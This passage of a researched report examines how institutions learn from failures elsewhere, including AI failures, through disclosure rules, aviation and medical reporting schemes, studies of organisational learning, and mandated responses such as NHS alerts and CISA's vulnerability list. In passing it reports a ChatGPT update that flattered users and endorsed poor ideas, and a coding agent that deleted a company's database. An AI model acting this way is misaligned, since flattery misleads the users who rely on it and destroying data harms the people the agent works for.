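Only 84 of the 278 general statements matched both the technology and the harm. A company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice, for example, might have warned investors about chatbots or about injuries, but not about chatbots causing injuries. General warnings have become much more common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks had risen from 4% to over 43%.

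The search probably missed few disclosures, since the researchers found no others when they read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, but removing the top five companies barely changes the result. Of the remaining incidents, 92.5% still had neither kind of specific disclosure.

The study does not show that companies broke the law. They generally have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an error that ruins one person's life may cost a large company almost nothing. The incidents that appeared in filings mostly led to formal legal action or had large financial effects, such as the reported losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. A hospital or agency looking for warnings about a supplier's AI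 would therefore learn little from the supplier's filings.

### Two legal bargains for candour

Some laws offer protection in exchange for information. A legal privilege keeps the reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits. Aviation has a different arrangement, which began after an avoidable crash.

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. A year later it transferred the handling of reports to NASA, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

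Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA. Analysts may call the sender for more details. They then remove anything that identifies the sender and add selected reports to a public database. They also issue warnings about urgent hazards.

The FAA may not use these reports to NASA to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. If it discovers a violation in another way, it waives the fine or licence suspension as long as the person sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was accidental and did not show a lack of competence, and the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation.

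| | Patient safety privilege | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation | The reporter's identity and, within limits, the reporter's licence and money |
| What it leaves unprotected | The medical record, and the hospital's liability to patients | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and liability to injured people |
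| What an injured person can use | The medical record, witnesses and outside experts | Witnesses, physical evidence and facts from official investigations |
| Who can learn from the reports | Mainly member hospitals | Anyone who searches the database |

Privilege could disadvantage a victim more when AI is involved. A family suing over a missed case of sepsis can obtain the patient's chart, but perhaps not the hospital's analysis of why the model gave a low score. The chart may not show which version of the model was running or what the alert threshold was. Hospitals should record the version and threshold in ordinary records, outside the protected analysis, so that the family can obtain them.

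The evidence that legal protection increases reporting is mixed. Schwartz cites a 2003 survey of all 50 states that found about as much under-reporting where reports were confidential as where they were not. Doctors in New Zealand, where injured patients receive compensation without proving fault, under-report almost as much as American doctors. In the United States, doctors in specialties that patients seldom sue don't report more than others. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for under-reporting, all three comparisons should have shown a clear difference.

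But privilege seems to affect what hospitals discuss afterwards. A small hospital in South Carolina told Schwartz that peer reviews by nurses could be very useful, but that it did not hold them because lawyers could obtain the results. A manager at another hospital said staff discussed errors more openly after the hospital became a patient safety organisation. These are only two accounts, but they suggest that the law has more influence on managers, who understand the rules of evidence, than on nurses deciding whether to fill in a form.

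Aviation gives people a stronger personal reason to report. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and a pilot who sends one may avoid losing a licence. A 2001 Danish law required aviation staff to report safety problems and protected them from punishment if they did. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law introduced the duty and the protection together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise.

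### Confidential learning or public accountability

Confidentiality makes the most sense for near misses, because nobody needs the information to claim compensation. McGregor argues that AI needs aviation's blameless culture, in which people treat a first failure as a chance to learn. The non-profit MITRE already runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as tampering with a model, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Errors that no attacker caused, such as a wrong sepsis score, would not belong there.

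Secrecy is harder to defend when people have been hurt, because victims need to know what happened to them and other institutions need to know which product failed. Confidentiality can also help an organisation continue a harmful practice, as the Australian government did with Robodebt while tribunal rulings against it went unpublished. Companies can benefit from openness too. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor warns that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible.

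Governments can use different approaches for different events. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on systems in other fields and favour combining different kinds of reporting. In aviation, people can report near misses without having their identities disclosed, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes detailed findings. Richards and colleagues note that much of aviation's progress on safety is credited to public records like these.

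US law also bars people from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use facts its investigators collected. A law on AI incidents could copy this rule. After a death or many wrongful benefit refusals, an independent investigator would name the product and publish the cause. Victims could not present the investigator's conclusions in court, but they could still obtain the logs and hire their own experts.

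Developers would probably resist, because a published report would show victims' lawyers which documents to ask for. Developers would be unlikely to take part voluntarily in the most serious cases, so the investigator would need the power to demand records.

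## What makes an institution act on a failure elsewhere

Publishing a full account of a failure does not ensure that other institutions will act on it. In 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on the Concorde airliner. Air France flew the same aircraft but did not make the changes, as investigators discovered after one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) cites the case as a sign that airlines learn unevenly even under heavy regulation.

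*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a research review, lists three conditions for learning in its title. Court opinions, incident databases and safety reports mainly provide the opportunity. A hospital that reads about a faulty model may still have no pressing reason to test its own, or no staff who know how.

### Surgeons and their colleagues' failures

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied 71 surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning a new kind of heart bypass, done while the heart is still beating. The data covered 6,516 operations between October 1999 and September 2009. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. For each operation, the researchers counted the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon and of other surgeons at the same hospital. They allowed for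 the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

The table converts their coefficients into the effect of one earlier operation.

| Earlier operation | Change in the next patient's odds of dying |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower |
| The surgeon's own failure | 19% higher |
| A colleague's success | No clear change |
| A colleague's failure | 3.5% lower |

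Surgeons differed widely in how many failures they had seen. An increase of one standard deviation in colleagues' failures was associated with a 37.5% improvement in outcomes, but this result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

KC and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people assign blame. A surgeon whose patient dies may blame bad luck or the severity of the illness and see nothing to change. When a colleague's patient dies, the same surgeon is more likely to suspect a mistake and try to avoid it. KC and colleagues did not observe what the surgeons thought, so this explanation is an interpretation.

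Blaming a failure on the people involved could make others less likely to act on it. A lawyer who reads about *Mata v. Avianca* may conclude that the lawyers in that case were careless, and that a careful lawyer has nothing to worry about.

The surgeons also had advantages that most users of AI lack. They worked in the same hospital as the people who failed, knew the operation well and could see whether the patient lived. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* notes that people learn from mistakes especially where they get corrective feedback. A nurse who reads a risk score gets little such feedback, and a hospital in another state gets none unless somebody sends it. The study of surgeons is therefore better evidence for discussing AI errors among colleagues than for collecting them in a distant database.

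Evidence about whole organisations is older and less precise. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study* (2000) describes research by Anne Miner and colleagues, who reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories. They found that organisations sometimes learn from another's failure, and that a failure can change practice across an industry. Histories can show that this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

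### Disasters get attention and near misses do not

In October 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated only briefly. In January 2003 the same fault occurred during the launch of Columbia. That shuttle was lost with its crew of seven, and investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

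Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) tested whether this pattern is general. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study analysed more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. A year later, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% from a success. They learned little from near misses and small failures.

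An organisation that keeps 89% of its knowledge each year will lose half of it in about six years. *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (University of Texas at Austin, 2016) describes a similar cycle, in which a firm focuses on safety after a serious accident, at the expense of efficiency and innovation, until the effect wears off. A court or hospital that tightens its AI rules after a scandal may also relax them once staff have left and the software has worked for a few years.

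These findings concern an organisation's own failures. A disaster elsewhere probably gets less attention. Most AI errors are also closer to the Atlantis launch than to Columbia's, because they cause no disaster that would prompt an investigation.

Blame can also waste the attention a failure attracts. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai says managers may dismiss people, or even a whole workforce, when they should be studying what went wrong. Executives told the management scholar Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2% to 5% of the failures in their organisations were blameworthy, but that they treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy.

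### Why several causes teach more than one

Haunschild and Sullivan asked which kinds of accident airlines learn from. They used US safety investigators' reports from 1983 to 1997 and sorted the causes of each accident or lesser incident into 23 categories. They then measured how varied the causes were:

variety = −(sum of p × ln p over all categories)

where p is the share of causes in a category. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. The number of causes is the same in the last two cases, but the causes are more varied in the last.

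Airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. Across 1,781 observations, one per airline per year, the average rate was 4.07 events (accidents or incidents) per 100,000 departures. A rise of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The same rise in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer.

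An airline executive described two incidents at the airline. A pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. Each incident looked like an employee's carelessness until the airline considered them together and noticed that its staff were rushing because it put so much weight on leaving on time.

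An airline with a run of similar accidents can keep blaming the same kind of person. Airlines with more varied accidents later had fewer errors attributed to pilots, though the data cannot show whether pilots made fewer mistakes or investigators became slower to blame them. Having more past errors of one type reduced later errors of that type only for accidents with a single cause.

This suggests that an AI incident report should cover more than the model. A report that the alert threshold was too low, the ward was short of staff and nobody had tested the model locally gives another hospital three things to check, while a report that the doctor ignored the alert gives it only its doctors' behavior to change. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety in an airline's own accidents. They did not test whether a varied account of somebody else's accident works as well, though that is a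 reasonable guess.

Haunschild and Sullivan's evidence on learning from others is narrower. Only "generalist" airlines, those flying many types of aircraft, improved as the whole industry gained experience. The researchers measured industry experience by total distance flown, which also rises as technology and regulation improve, so they could not isolate the effect of other airlines' accidents. They suggest that generalists may have better access to information, face more pressure from regulators and employ people to analyse industry data. If they are right, a large hospital group will get more from the same AI warning than a small clinic, which may need someone else to work out how the warning applies to it.

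### A method that finds learning in random numbers

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on much of this research. It lists the three main studies, of surgeons, rockets and airlines, among those that use similar statistical models. The usual method estimates the risk of failure from running totals of past successes and past failures. The paper applied this method to simulated data in which each attempt had a fixed 1% chance of failing, so no learning was possible. The results still showed strong evidence of learning from failure.

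Part of the problem comes from how the totals grow. Suppose an organisation succeeds four times and then fails. During that run, its total of past failures stays at zero while its total of past successes climbs, so the failure comes when the success total is at its highest. The same pattern repeats in every later run that ends in a failure. In the model's estimates, successes therefore raise the risk and, to balance this, failures lower it. Running totals also drift over time in a way that makes chance results look statistically significant.

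The paper then examined 111,719 American liver transplants. The usual method again suggested that transplant centres learned from deaths, but the apparent effect was only half as large as in random data. A better method, which looked at what happened to the next patient, found little sign of learning. If a patient had died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre had a risk of dying about 0.7 percentage points higher than usual, against an average of about 1.2%.

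As the paper says, this does not refute the three studies. It casts the most doubt on the launch study, because the method produces that study's central finding even from random data. Surgeons' own failures were followed by worse outcomes, which is the opposite pattern, so this flaw is unlikely to have created that result. The simulations did not include colleagues' failures, so the result most relevant to this subject remains untested. Haunschild and Sullivan's main measure is the variety of causes rather than a running total.

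Direct observation is less encouraging than the statistics. The paper cites fieldwork by Tucker and Edmondson, who watched nurses deal with everyday problems and concluded that hospitals were not learning from those problems. The research as a whole shows that people can learn from others' failures, but not that institutions reliably do so unprompted.

### The failures that drop out of sight

An institution that looks to others for guidance also sees a biased sample. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) argues that the organisations available for study are mostly survivors. Risky practices can therefore look beneficial even if they make no difference on average.

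Suppose 200 agencies adopt software to process claims. Half choose a cautious system, which cuts each agency's costs by 5%. The other half choose a risky system, which cuts costs by 15% at 50 agencies and raises them by 5% at the other 50. The agencies whose costs rose quietly switch the system off and stop talking about it.

| | Agencies that adopted it | True average saving | Agencies still using it | Average saving among them |
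|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 100 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Risky system | 100 | 5% | 50 | 15% |

The two systems save the same on average, but the risky one is as likely to fail as to succeed. An official who surveys current users will find that the risky system saves three times as much, because agencies where it failed have abandoned it. If 10 of the 50 failures become public, its apparent saving falls to about 11.7%, still more than double the true average. Registers of AI systems in current use would repeat the error unless they also kept entries for abandoned systems.

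Better records would not solve the whole problem. Krakovsky (2004) reports Denrell's view that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it ended, calling a bold decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, they said they were interested in success.

### Making the recipient answer

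*No Firm Is an Island* studied large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011 and found that the bodies overseeing them were a major driver of learning. How strongly and actively these bodies monitored airlines influenced how fast the airlines learned from failure. Two American and two British mechanisms show what such monitoring can involve.

| Device | Who must respond | Time allowed | What they must do |
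|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations of the US National Transportation Safety Board | The Department of Transportation | 90 days | Accept or refuse in writing, with reasons for a refusal |
| Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths, England and Wales | Whoever the coroner addresses | 56 days | State what they will do, or why they will do nothing |
| National patient safety alerts, England | The NHS bodies that each alert names | A date in each alert | Complete the listed actions and declare that they have |
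| The US list of known exploited vulnerabilities | Federal civilian agencies | A date for each flaw, often two or three weeks away | Repair the software or stop using it |

The Safety Board cannot order anyone to act. It publishes each recommendation, judges every reply acceptable or unacceptable, and keeps the case open until it is satisfied or gives up. By its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, though the Board decides what counts as adoption and can accept an alternative to what it first asked for. Recommendations also go to companies and state governments, but only the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, is legally required to reply.

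A high adoption rate can also hide long delays. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the Board began calling for technology that automatically stops a train before a crash. Tracking kept the recommendation active, but it took a law to get the equipment installed. Congress passed that law in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing the equipment on the required lines at the end of 2020.

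If a coroner in England or Wales investigates a death and believes that something should change to prevent further deaths, the coroner must write to whoever has the power to change it, even if they are far from where the person died. In October 2022 a London coroner wrote to Meta, Pinterest and other technology companies after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of material about self-harm, some of it selected by the platforms' algorithms.

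The reports and replies are normally published, so another hospital or company can read both, but recipients face no penalty for failing to reply. In 2023, France and colleagues examined 704 reports about deaths involving medicines and found that 630 of the 1,245 expected replies (51%) were missing from the judiciary's website. Some replies may have been sent but not posted, so the true response rate was probably higher. Even when recipients reply, they are only promising to act, and nobody has the routine job of checking later whether they did.

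### Making the recipient repair the fault

An NHS safety alert lists specific actions that hospitals must complete by a set date, even if the accident happened elsewhere. Senior managers have to oversee the work, and the care regulator can take failure to comply into account.

The history of feeding tubes shows that a hospital can declare it has acted on a safety alert without making its wards safer. Staff pass a thin tube through a patient's nose into the stomach, and if the tube enters a lung instead, feeding through it can kill the patient. English hospitals received alerts about this in 2005, 2011 and 2013. In 2016 the NHS issued another, after finding 95 cases between September 2011 and March 2016 in which feed or medicine had gone into a patient's airways or chest. The most common error was misreading an X-ray, often by doctors who did not seem to have had the training that the 2011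 alert required.

With more than 3 million tubes used in that time, the reported rate was about one in 32,000. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the alerts, which may well have prevented other cases. But a central record of completed actions could not have shown which doctors still lacked the training.

Computer security has the most demanding of the four mechanisms. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of software flaws that attackers were known to be using. A binding directive required federal civilian agencies to repair each listed flaw by a set date. An attack on another organization is enough to trigger this duty, whether or not the agency has been attacked itself or considers the flaw a serious risk.

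CISA reported in 2023 that agencies repaired flaws on its list of those attackers are using an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. Agencies would probably repair these flaws faster even without a directive, so this comparison probably overstates the directive's effect. The security company Bitsight made a more useful comparison in 2024, between federal agencies and organisations that could read the same list but did not have to follow it. The agencies were 56% more likely to meet the deadlines. They may also have had better security staff, but the gap suggests that organisations are more likely to repair flaws in time when a warning comes with a binding deadline.

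CISA's and Bitsight's figures measure repairs, though, not break-ins avoided. An agency could repair every listed flaw on time and still lose its data through an unlisted one. Measuring the benefit would require comparing attacks on similar organisations with and without a duty to repair listed flaws, which is hard because victims often keep attacks quiet.

The repair list is the easiest of the four devices to check. A program can scan a network and report whether a flaw remains, but verifying a hospital's claim that it trained its doctors requires a visit and a sample of records.

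### Letting the vendor fix it

Institutions sometimes don't need to learn from a failure elsewhere because the vendor can fix it for all of them. If an AI scribe adds drugs that nobody mentioned, its developer can correct the program and send the new version to every clinic overnight. No clinic has to read a report, hold a meeting or admit to an error. This is the fastest and most complete way to spread a correction when the fault is in a widely used product.

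Relying on a vendor to fix a failure for all its customers works best for software that the vendor runs on its own computers. When customers control the upgrade, they can put it off, as many hospitals did with Epic's revised sepsis model.

The same route can also spread a fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The crashes affected customers on the same morning, including hospitals that had never made a mistake with the product. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

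A faulty AI update may be harder to notice than a crashed computer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it began flattering users and endorsing poor ideas. The company withdrew the update within days, after users complained publicly. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at spotting drug interactions, far fewer people could have noticed and complained.

Customers can limit this risk by taking updates in stages. Suppose a vendor has 100 hospital customers, and a faulty update harms one patient a day at each hospital for five days before anyone notices. Sending the update to every hospital at once would harm 500 patients, while sending it to five hospitals first and waiting a week would harm 25. But staging also delays good updates to the other 95 hospitals by a week, which matters if an update repairs a dangerous fault. Vendors therefore need a faster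 route for urgent repairs, though updates sent that way are the most likely to contain a mistake that nobody has caught.

Customers also learn nothing about their own practice from an update. After a vendor corrects a clinic's AI scribe, the doctors may still sign notes without reading them, which would leave the clinic just as unprepared for the next fault or the next product. A notice sent with each repair would help more if it explained how customers could have caught the fault.

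### Adapting the devices to AI

One of these mechanisms already covers some AI software. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it. The flaw let strangers run their own code on computers hosting Langflow. It fitted the list because it was an ordinary security fault with a reference number, a software update that fixed it and a simple test for whether a system still had it.

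Most of the AI failures in courts, hospitals and benefits offices have none of these. An inaccurate sepsis model, for example, has no reference number, and no scan finds it. Kumar and colleagues provide one of these for AI agents by giving every record in their registry a permanent identifier, modeled on the numbers that security specialists use. Two hospitals, or a hospital and a regulator, could then be sure they were discussing the same failure.

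They also propose using the records to find gaps in safety tests. They compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every case involves an attacker, and together the cases cover three of the registry's 12 kinds of entry point. But the registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, such as when the coding agent deleted a company's database. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test without being checked for damage it does on its own.

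Turning a failure elsewhere into a test is a promising way to make an institution act on it, because the result is specific to that institution. A court could give its research tool the question that led another court's tool to invent a case. The court would find it hard to ignore if its own tool failed, although passing would not prove the tool safe. Kumar and colleagues state that their records cannot show how often agents fail or whether safeguards work.

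Sidhu and colleagues have drawn up monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template. They want records to include the organisation's decisions and approvals as well as technical logs, which fits the airline evidence on the value of looking at several causes. The guidelines and template would improve the warning, but they do not require the institution that receives it to act. GovAI's proposal that somebody check developers' repairs comes closer to the Safety Board's practice of keeping a file open, though it is aimed at developers, not hospitals or courts. White House rules require federal agencies to stop using non-compliant high-impact AI, but a failure at another agency does not trigger that requirement.

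An AI safety alert for hospitals could work without a software repair. After an AI scribe puts a made-up drug history in a patient's notes at one clinic, the alert might give every hospital 30 days to state which version it uses, compare a sample of notes with the recordings, and report the number of false statements. If 2% of notes contain a false statement, checking 50 notes has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 150 raises that to 95%. A hospital that checked 50 notes and found nothing could therefore declare the action complete in good faith and still have the fault.

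No published trial seems to have tested any of these measures on AI failures. The most useful trial would separate the effect of a warning from the effect of having to answer it. Every hospital would receive the same alert, and a random half would also have to reply by a set date. Because the replies would show only which hospitals had complied, independent reviewers would count errors in samples of every hospital's notes from before the alert and six months after it, to see whether patients' records had become more accurate.
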